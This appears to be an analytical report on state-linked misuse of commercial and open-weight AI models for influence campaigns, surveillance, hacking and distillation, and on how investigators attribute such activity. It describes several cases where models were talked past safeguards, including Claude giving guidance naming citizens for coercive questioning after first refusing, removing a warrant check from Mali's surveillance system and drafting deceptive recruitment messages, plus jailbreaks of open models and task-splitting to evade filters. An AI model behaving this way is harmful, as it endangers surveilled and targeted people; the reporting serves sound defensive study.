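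BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold an election manipulation platform that it presented as a defence against disinformation. The platform mainly targeted Malaysia. Anthropic found that the operators had used Claude to build software that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and exploited disputes over race, religion and royalty. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts, which each behaved like a real person for a while before joining a campaign. Its sham news site, Malaysia Pulse, published rewritten Malaysian reporting and uncredited articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets. The Russian and Chinese governments may therefore have gained a Malaysian outlet without being customers.

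One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. This doesn't show that the prime minister's office had hired the firm. The firm was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, and might have wanted to impress it. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, but those were the operators' own figures. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities.

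A Chinese case has a clearer connection to government. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs and posed as Americans complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. ChatGPT wrote comments and drew comic strips, which fake accounts posted on X with links to real news stories. The users also asked for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

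### A known country but no known sponsor

Sometimes investigators can identify where the users are but not whom they work for. In the same June 2026 investigation, OpenAI banned another group of Chinese accounts, which it named "Tech and Tariffs". Their users asked for cartoons attacking American trade policy and specified that President Trump should appear but China's leader, Xi Jinping, should not. They also asked for the kind of risk assessments of protests and petitioners that a police officer might want, and one user called their social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood websites with comments. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably supporting the Communist Party's interests but couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

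OpenAI connects this group to X accounts that falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, although none of those posts appeared to contain text from its models. It also suggests the campaigns served China's industrial strategy. The company was a target and has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres, so its explanation of the motive deserves some caution. It acknowledges that Americans were already worried about energy prices, and neither campaign had a measurable effect on the debate.

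In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed a more elaborate operation involving the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an "expert community" in Israel. The site listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the site's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

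The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that promoted the site. They connected through VPNs and asked the model to remove any sign that they were Russian speakers. But an article on the site, which ChatGPT had not written, called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", which is what Germans call a coalition of parties with those colours.

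OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but did not name a sponsor. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators. Most posts had few views, though related Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

### Surveillance for a government

A surveillance operation has no public audience, so the Breakout Scale does not apply. A better measure of its size is how many people it can watch.

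Some of the users Anthropic caught in covert influence and surveillance were probably officials. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two units that it links, with high confidence, to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. In China, a user connected to a police academy asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

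Other governments appear to have used contractors. The user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria was interested in fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army. With tools other than Claude, the user copied conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The user then had Claude help turn the conversations into profiles of people who were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families, and so might agree to inform on the fighters.

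Anthropic describes a user's attempts to recruit informants but reports no success. The user did not speak Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

Anthropic has low confidence that this user was a contractor, but the evidence that the user was connected to the Chinese state is stronger. The user singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, and using those relatives as leverage would require help from China's domestic security services.

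Anthropic attributes a set of daily Chinese political briefings to a contractor, with medium confidence. The user told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government. The model processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them in official terms, for example by putting "human rights violations" in quotation marks. Some briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. These recommendations are better evidence of who read the briefings than of who wrote them, because either a contractor or a government office could have written them.

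Mali's system covers by far the most people. The intelligence agency's consultant in Bamako used Claude to design Lakana 360, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. According to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), it can capture calls and texts, and recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards. It also picks out people who use encryption or a VPN. The 25 million figure is the number of cards the system can monitor, not the number of people the agency has investigated.

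Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain certain records. According to Anthropic, the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

### Who reached an audience

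The influence campaigns hid their sponsors in very different ways, but most reached few people. The table uses the companies' own ratings.

| Operation | Stated link to a state | Where the material appeared | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | User associated with law enforcement | X, Pixiv, Blogspot, YouTube | No rating |
| Three Iranian institutions | Each account linked to a named state body | Iranian platforms and foreign social media | Three |
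| Radio Lengo Songo | Russian state-directed | FM radio, Telegram, local news | Four |
| "Deadshot" | UAE officials, high confidence | Several social media platforms | Three |
| STOIC | None named | Social media and its own websites | Two |
| LKM Company | No evidence of government direction | Its own websites and X | Two |
| BBS Bilisim | No confirmed government client | X, its own news site, YouTube | Two |
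| Chinese posts on data centres and tariffs | Probable firm with provincial clients; for the tariff group, unknown | X | One |
| International Burke Institute | Russian origin, no named sponsor | Its own website and social media | Three, lower end |

AI models have made posts easy to write, but operators still have to reach readers. OpenAI's findings on a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, allow a rare comparison. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets in answer to a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

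Another user, probably in Russia, wrote articles that established African news websites published under the name of an invented scholar, Manuel Godsin. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four because of these articles, although its Facebook pages had few followers.

State broadcasters have the same advantage and don't have to persuade an outside editor. Anthropic removed four accounts after concluding with high confidence that their users had supplied content to Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, whose articles went to the outlet's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti. That user also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions and scripts for live broadcasts, at least one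 of which went on air.

Anthropic found that the material reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed it. This is plausible because those outlets already had large, regular audiences and professional editors, but there are few figures for individual items. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's text had about 2,000 views, and the company doesn't know how much of the outlets' total output involved the model. The evidence doesn't show that AI increased the outlets' audiences.

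The other campaigns may also have had low reach because the companies found them early. Anthropic can see the planning, so it can ban the users before their campaign gains followers. This collection would not include a campaign that reached a large audience without a provider noticing.

Sponsors may have to give up some secrecy to reach a larger audience. Sputnik and RT are known to belong to the Russian state, which is one reason the users passed claims through a chain of outlets until the claims seemed independently confirmed. Newly invented accounts conceal their sponsor better, but they start with no followers. Radio Lengo Songo had both a local identity and regular listeners, but Wagner had to found and fund the station to get them. Papers from the organisation that later supplied its propaganda leaked, and a former worker there talked to journalists.

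## Why would a state use a foreign company's model instead of its own?

Chinese companies make capable AI models, some of which anyone can download and run in private. Yet police, propaganda and hacking groups linked to the Chinese state have repeatedly used American services, whose owners closed the accounts and published what the groups had been doing. These groups may have wanted a foreign company as cover, or they may only have wanted to work faster.

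### What each motive predicts

There are four likely motives, and each leads us to expect different behaviour:

- **Deniability.** The state wants a private company between itself and the act. Its users should keep anything that identifies the state out of their requests. On Canfil's reasoning about hired hackers, they should also go on using outsiders after the state has good models of its own.
- **Capability.** The foreign model is better. Users should want the strongest version for their hardest work, and put up with trouble and expense to reach it.
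- **Labour and language.** The state is short of programmers, analysts or people who speak Arabic. Users should hand over routine work as well as difficult work, and any competent model should do.
- **Habit.** Employees use the tools they already know, as office workers do elsewhere. Accounts should be personal and the work miscellaneous, with little sign that anyone senior chose the service.

A shortage of staff explains why a government would use AI, but not why it would choose a foreign model over a domestic one. Most countries, including Mali and Yemen, have no good model of their own, so this question arises mainly for China.

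### Hiding from the provider and hiding from the public

A false name or a VPN is weak evidence of a user's motive, because Anthropic's regional blocks force all its users in China, Russia and Iran, including civilian scientists, to hide where they are. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

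What users tell the model after logging in is better evidence. One user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had Claude look for goods that Russian government and defence customers probably wanted. Claude drafted emails to suppliers that presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation to hide the real customer. But the user also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that named the European export controls and explained how to get round them through a third country. The user wanted to deceive the suppliers and the customs authorities, but only had to deceive Anthropic about being in Russia.

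Hackers have been just as careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts whose work matched Chinese intelligence needs, including phishing aimed at Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The hackers reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address used to register at least one of the ChatGPT accounts. A group that wanted to keep its account separate from its attacks would have created a second address, which takes only a few minutes.

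The operators cared a great deal about hiding from their audiences, and AI helped them do so. The user whom Anthropic links to the UAE government wanted UN testimony to look independent, but also gave Claude a file naming the officials who were to receive the work. The operators wanted the material they produced to be deniable, but there is little sign that they chose a foreign company's model for that reason.

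A sponsor that chose a commercial model for cover, and used it carefully, would be much less likely to appear in a company's report. The published cases show that many state-linked users had other motives, but they don't rule out a more careful group that wanted cover.

### Saving work, and finding a better model

OpenAI thought the hackers interested in Taiwan cared more about speed and local language than about new methods of attack. The hackers asked for phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, then adjusted the tone and swapped in regional terms.

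That was in October 2025, when models could do less. Anthropic's 2026 cases include work that would once have needed whole departments. The company describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups, including Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

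A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Some users clearly thought the foreign model was worth some trouble. The platform that served military-linked life scientists returned to Claude within days of losing its accounts, although it could already send requests to other companies' models, as we would expect if capability was the motive.

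Model quality doesn't explain another of Anthropic's cases well. A researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks to plan work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the topic on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Open-weight models had probably overtaken both by then, May 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. Someone looking for the best available model would have gone elsewhere, which suggests that the researcher knew Claude and liked using it.

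Other evidence suggests that some state employees use foreign models out of habit rather than on orders. OpenAI found accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media, and it thought these uses were "individual rather than institutional". In Iran, two domestic security units that shared no code or staff each used Claude to fix similar problems with the same surveillance database. If a ministry had told them to use Claude, it would probably have had the work done only once.

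The habit of using a foreign model can become procedure, however. A local state security bureau in China used Claude for daily briefings on overseas activists, then wrote up the method as a manual for colleagues to follow. The manual included a prompt telling the model to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

On this evidence, most of the state-linked users whom companies caught used AI to save work, and chose a foreign model because they were familiar with it or thought it was better. They disguised their access because the companies blocked their regions.

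### What a private copy removes

A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no account record with a provider and does not risk a ban. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers who release a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban a user, add safeguards when they discover a weakness, or withdraw the model.

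Users can also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but often they don't need to. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI had a similar experience with other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but testers got round the refusals by asking again a few times.

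A private copy is also stable, because nobody else can retire a model stored on the user's own disk. The bird flu researcher had to switch to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.

If an agency runs a model on its own computers, no foreign company holds a copy of its prompts, though the agency's servers may still store them and an employee could leak them. The agency loses this advantage if it rents someone else's computers to run the model. The Russian malware that took its commands from an open-weight Qwen model, for example, reached the model through Hugging Face, an American host that could cut it off.

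### How far behind are the models a state can download?

Open-weight models are less capable than the best commercial ones, and researchers usually measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many test results to find when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

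Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind commercial models when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since, because a downloaded model doesn't improve while commercial ones do. An agency that wants to stay within three months of commercial models has to keep replacing the model it downloaded.

The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on a combined measure of hacking ability, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, puts the average gap in general ability at four months for January to May 2026.

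AISI found that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model, was further behind closed models on long hacking tasks than on short ones. On individual hacking problems, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In an attack on a simulated company network, a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards this second result as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and because a stalled attack doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Still, the pattern is plausible, since a long attack gives a model more chances to lose track of what it is doing.

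These figures also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers train their models on public test questions, intentionally or not.

A lag of several months may not matter for a given task. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a test involving its own browser, Firefox, also supports it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and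 built attacks that worked when someone opened a web page. It succeeded against six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Comparing open models with the very best closed ones may also exaggerate what a hostile state gives up by using an open model, because such a state can't easily use the best closed models for hacking. Anthropic found hackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but found none using the more powerful Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Even so, the models the hackers used were better than the open ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the open model GLM-5.2 as less capable at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8, which belongs to one of the model families the hackers used.

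### Machines and people

Large open models need a lot of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because its computers could not meet demand. China as a whole is short of AI chips. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States.

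A few machines may be enough to run a model for a police bureau, which doesn't have to serve millions of customers. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before. Such small models are more than capable of translating articles or rewriting posts.

Open models may be cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for using a model on a company's servers. An agency that hosts its own copy has to buy the machines and pay people to maintain them, even when no one is using them. A poor government may find it harder to hire the engineers than to buy the machines, which is perhaps why Mali's intelligence service relied on one consultant and a Claude subscription to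 design its system.

### States and contractors that already run their own

The clearest published example of a state-linked user with both foreign and domestic models is GTG-17002, Anthropic's name for a group or individual in China. Anthropic thinks this was a defence researcher, and linked the accounts to Chinese research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. The software worked out what enemy radars and missile batteries could detect, ranked which to suppress first, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days.

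Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early warning radar and several air bases.

The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected the finished software to it so that the model could operate the tools. Anthropic doesn't identify that model or explain why the researcher wanted two. A likely reason is that Claude was better at writing the software, while military users would have to run the software on a network with no outside connection. Mali's surveillance platform divided the work in the same way.

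According to one insider, Chinese teams have also run open-weight models for covert influence campaigns. OpenAI learned of these teams only because the insider, a user linked to law enforcement, mentioned them to ChatGPT. Providers would find nothing if an intelligence service used private models for everything, so we can infer very little from the few known cases about how common the practice is.

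### Moving a commercial model's abilities into a private one

Distillation means training a private "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". A state could use it to get some of a commercial model's ability, then run the student without an account. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic objects to companies secretly training their own models on Claude's output. It says Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent a combined nearly 3 million requests a day.

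A model trained on another model's answers doesn't inherit that model's safeguards. If the new model's developer publishes the weights, any government can run it where neither model's developer can see it. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, models trained this way gained dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contained little about weapons or hacking, because general reasoning carries over.

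According to Anthropic, Zhipu specifically sought hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3. Its researchers made practice hacking problems from public data on software flaws, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. They had first tried Claude Fable, but its safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to the other two models, whose safeguards they considered weaker. GLM-5.3 later broke into Firefox at a cost of $1,000 each time.

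US security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies in September 2026. China had earlier argued that companies in both countries distil models. That is a fair point about the technique, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate, but Anthropic objects to companies taking its answers through fake accounts and without permission.

It is less clear how much distillation explains the small gap between open and closed models. Open models were already close behind before the campaigns that Anthropic describes. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, was only 71 days behind the best closed model. Meta is not among the companies that Anthropic accuses. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026.

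The amount of copying doesn't match the quality of the models very well either. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba than to Moonshot (over 23 million in the same three months) or Zhipu (over 3.4 million in 17 days), but Moonshot has the best open model overall and Zhipu has the best one at hacking. This comparison is rough, because the periods differ and Anthropic can't count copying from its rivals' models. Distillation probably helped these companies, but they also have their own researchers, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise what they copied.

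None of the published accounts shows a government ordering a distillation campaign, and the companies had good commercial reasons of their own. A state that wants to act deniably benefits indirectly, because a company takes the risk of being caught with fake accounts and the state later downloads a better model.

### Which option suits which job

A careful sponsor would divide its work between foreign and private models according to how much the text reveals. The text involved in sorting stolen emails, profiling a dissident or editing a report on a covert campaign identifies the target and often the state. These jobs are also fairly easy, so a model on a private machine can do them well enough. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automated work, which includes much of the paperwork of surveillance.

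Commercial models make more sense for short, difficult jobs that don't reveal much. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software needn't mention a government, and legitimate security researchers ask for similar help. For such a job, using a model several months ahead of the state's own may be worth the risk of a ban. A commercial service also suits a sponsor that would lose little if exposed. A report describing their accounts would do less damage to a known propaganda body than to a spy trying to recruit informants.

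A government without engineers might use a commercial model to build a system and a local one to run it, as Mali did. To do without a foreign provider altogether, a state needs its own machines and staff, and it must accept a model some months old. China is the obvious candidate, at least for its better-funded services.

Many of the users whom companies caught acted against this reasoning. The Chinese law enforcement user gave ChatGPT status reports that needed only light editing and described the whole programme. GTG-17002 had a private model available and still let Anthropic see the targets in Taiwan. These users seem to have been busy and to have chosen a convenient tool. If their employers start to enforce better habits, or if private models become as convenient, such users will disappear from the companies' reports, even if they are doing just as much.

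## How can anyone tell that a state is behind the activity?

Evidence about a sponsor can come from the AI provider or the victim. The provider has the account record, including whatever the user typed, so it may learn exactly what the user wanted without finding out whether it happened. The victim sees the damage and has traces of the operation, such as a server's address, malware or suspicious posts, but can't see the account. Neither is likely to see a government's instructions, so investigators usually have to infer the link to a state.

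### What an account record adds

A forensic investigator works backward from the damage and may trace it only to a rented server. An AI provider can read the operators' work in progress, including drafts, templates and notes to a manager, which sometimes describe the office where they work.

One user in the Chinese unit that compiled files on religious leaders told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic found that the unit's documents seemed to follow the formats of internal state security offices. They included "clue reports" and a section on how to pressure the subject of the file, headed with a term used by the United Front Work Department, the party body that co-opts or pressures outside groups. Another user in China said they edited an internal defence publication with a team of three, and had Claude draft briefings for restricted circulation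 among senior party, military or state security leaders.

The two Iranian domestic security units revealed even more about whom they worked for. Both supplied data to a central system called Arman. Each person's file there listed their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". One unit gave Claude the system's source code so that it could build a new interface. Anthropic also found signs that the units took assignments from senior officials and vetted candidates for government posts.

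These clues differ in strength. Anyone can claim a job title in a prompt, but an impostor would struggle to produce the source code of a government database and keep up the pretence through many routine requests. A contractor might also have that code, so even this evidence is better at showing whom the work was for than who employed the user.

Users may reveal their jobs because this helps them get a useful answer. OpenAI found a scam worker in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

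Investigators can also use the record to avoid assuming that a state ordered an operation just because it serves the state's interests. In Kenya, one user had Claude write batches of 50 posts that praised the energy minister and attacked the opposition. The posts plausibly helped the ruling coalition, but the same user also advertised shops this way, and Anthropic found no government involvement. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Some of the stories also suited India's interests, but Anthropic found no proof that the party or any state had directed or paid for the work.

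Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Its users had separate accounts but followed the same playbook. They sent drafts to an approval committee and repeatedly wrote "per our contract", and at least four worked for the movement's official media. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but couldn't verify it. An investigator would want similar evidence of contracts, approvals and salaries before concluding that a government was directing an operation.

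When users don't mention their employer, the provider has to rely on weaker clues. OpenAI banned a small group that emailed American officials and policy analysts while posing as a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, whereas Hong Kong usually uses traditional ones, and they worked mostly during mainland business hours. These clues suggest that the users were in mainland China, but they don't show that the state was involved, because a private fraudster in Shanghai would leave the same ones.

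All this evidence depends heavily on what users say about themselves. In its scam cases, OpenAI acknowledges that the scammers' own messages were its main source and that it couldn't verify the sums they mentioned. The Chinese law enforcement case calls for the same caution because, as CyberScoop points out, OpenAI's description of a worldwide harassment programme began with a single user account. The matching posts that OpenAI found support the claim that the campaigns existed, but they don't confirm the staff numbers or the chain of command.

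A truthful user may not know the sponsor either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had described the job to a chatbot, the provider would have received an honest but misleading account.

### What resellers, stolen keys and missing logs remove

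A reseller can send several customers' requests through the same accounts, so investigators can't rely on their usual assumption that one account, or one group of linked accounts, belongs to one user. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba allegedly used to copy Claude's answers also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who treated shared accounts as proof of a shared owner would have mistaken three competing companies for one user.

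Even when the API key is stolen, the provider can learn something about who is behind the activity if the thief mentions an employer or a target, as long as the provider realises that the key's owner didn't write those words.

Zero data retention does more damage, because the job titles, templates and drafts that identified so many state-linked users would all be missing.

Some users spread the evidence across accounts. One Iranian user divided a malware project among 16 organisations on Claude's free service, each with a single operator, and presented much of it as ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into pieces. Anthropic connected the accounts and describes the user as Iranian, but does not name a sponsor.

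### Recognising hackers by their habits

Victims and security companies seldom have an account record, so they look for the attackers' habits. Hackers can replace a server or rename a file in minutes, but they are slower to change how they work. Over several attacks, analysts note how a group gets in, which tools it uses, how it moves through a network and whom it targets. They call these habits tactics, techniques and procedures. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, has pages on more than 140 groups. If a new attack matches a known group's habits closely enough, analysts attribute it to that group. The evidence linking the group to a government often comes from another source, such as an indictment.

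The hotel Wi-Fi attacks of 2026 show how attribution works and how it can go wrong. Microsoft (2026) found that the hackers redirected guests partly by changing responses from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. A few months earlier, Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) described a similar technique used on home and small-office routers and attributed it to Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group also called APT28 or Fancy Bear. According to CPO Magazine, the security company ReliaQuest had linked a campaign resembling the hotel attacks to the same group.

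Microsoft nevertheless attributed the hotel attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, the group linked to the SVR, because of several similarities. The hackers gained access to accounts by tricking people into entering a code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page, as another branch of Midnight Blizzard had done throughout 2025. They also copied email in a similar way, approached people through messaging apps and chose similar victims. Together, these suggested the SVR, despite one shared technique that suggested military intelligence. Microsoft thinks the two groups use similar methods but operate independently.

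A mistake here would have meant blaming the wrong Russian agency, but still the right country. Mistakes could be worse if groups from different countries began to use similar methods.

### Five groups played by one AI model

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether hacking groups would remain distinguishable if they all used the same AI agent. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled group that stays in a victim's systems for a long time. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five APTs: Russia's APT28, APT29 (Midnight Blizzard) and APT44, China's APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. They turned each group's MITRE ATT&CK page into instructions describing its aims and preferred techniques.

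The agents attacked two simulated networks. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines. The other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them, and had much stronger internal barriers. Another AI agent defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare. This defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work. Each of the five groups was tested on both networks against both defenders, for a total of 20 tests of about six hours each.

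The researchers measured how many machines the attacker took over, how soon the defender noticed, and how well the attacker imitated its assigned group. To measure the imitation, they calculated precision, the share of the techniques an agent used that appear on the official list for its group. An agent that used 40 techniques, 30 of them on the list, would score 75 per cent.

The attackers broke into the company network in all ten tests and took over 2 to 12 machines. On the other network, the researchers counted every test as a successful defence or a stalemate, although one attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

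All five imitation groups began by scanning the network, looking for services on it and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company tests, the attackers also took over Velociraptor, a security tool for managing the defender's machines, and used it to send their own commands. This wasn't in any group's profile. Balassone and colleagues conclude that a defender couldn't have used the early stages of the attack to tell the groups apart.

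Researchers conclude that an impostor could pass for a real state group. On the company network, precision ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus to 80 per cent for APT29. If almost anyone with a capable model can copy a group from its public page, a government could easily frame another country, which might lead to sanctions or indictments.

The evidence that the agents impersonated their assigned groups is weaker than the evidence that the agents looked alike. The precision scores compare each agent only with the group it was imitating. Many groups guess passwords and steal login details, so an agent with no assigned identity might also score well. A better test would compare the agent playing APT28 with the lists for the other four groups.

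Some of the supposed differences were also not very distinctive. The researchers present "pass the hash", which means logging in with a stolen password in its scrambled form, as a mark of the APT28 agent, but in their own results the Lazarus, APT41 and APT44 agents did it too. They associate the APT29 agent with a method of getting a network's central server to send its password data, but the APT44 agent also used this method.

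None of the imitating agents got in through targeted phishing, used custom malware, encrypted its communications with a control server or cleaned up its traces, all of which analysts look for in a real case. Microsoft attributed the hotel attacks based on phishing methods and the choice of victims, and the simulated attacks offered neither. An experienced analyst might therefore have recognised them as imitations.

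There are also doubts about the similarity between the agents. The researchers used one attacking model and one agent framework, which their own company had built. Human hackers might also have used the preset passwords that Velociraptor still had in the company network, but no human team attacked the networks for comparison. In a preliminary trial with a different framework and network, the agents again produced recognisable behaviour for APT28 and APT29, but the researchers haven't repeated the test for the other three groups. The results show that a shared tool can blur the differences between groups, but not how much it has done so in real attacks.

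### Skill and style as clues

Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, though investigators have often read it as a sign of a government. The French-speaking activist who attacked political organisations in spring 2026 worked alone, yet got into at least 14 of 42 targets, exploited an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic saw similar methods in GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking espionage group behind the hotel attacks.

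The activist and GTG-20006 still wanted different things, and Anthropic regards intent as the main remaining difference between states and other attackers. The activist published personal data about a political movement's supporters on the dark web, where anyone could look them up by name. GTG-20006 spent days using a stolen software kit to work out how a drone's vision system functioned, and it hid that it was reading people's WhatsApp messages. Publishing information embarrasses a target, whereas collecting it secretly mostly helps someone who plans to use it. Criminals also steal information secretly, so intent narrows the list of suspects but doesn't prove that a state is responsible.

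An author's style is another traditional clue, and AI can remove or replace it. In the Iranian opposition campaign, the users had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. In the fake Israeli institute case, the Russian word that gave the operators away appeared in an article that ChatGPT hadn't written.

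AI can also leave traces. One of the programs in the hotel attacks contained detailed comments explaining the reason for each coding decision, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft thinks the consistent style and thorough comments may mean that AI helped write it. The comments show what the author was trying to do, but they don't identify the author, because many other people's AI-written code would have similar comments.

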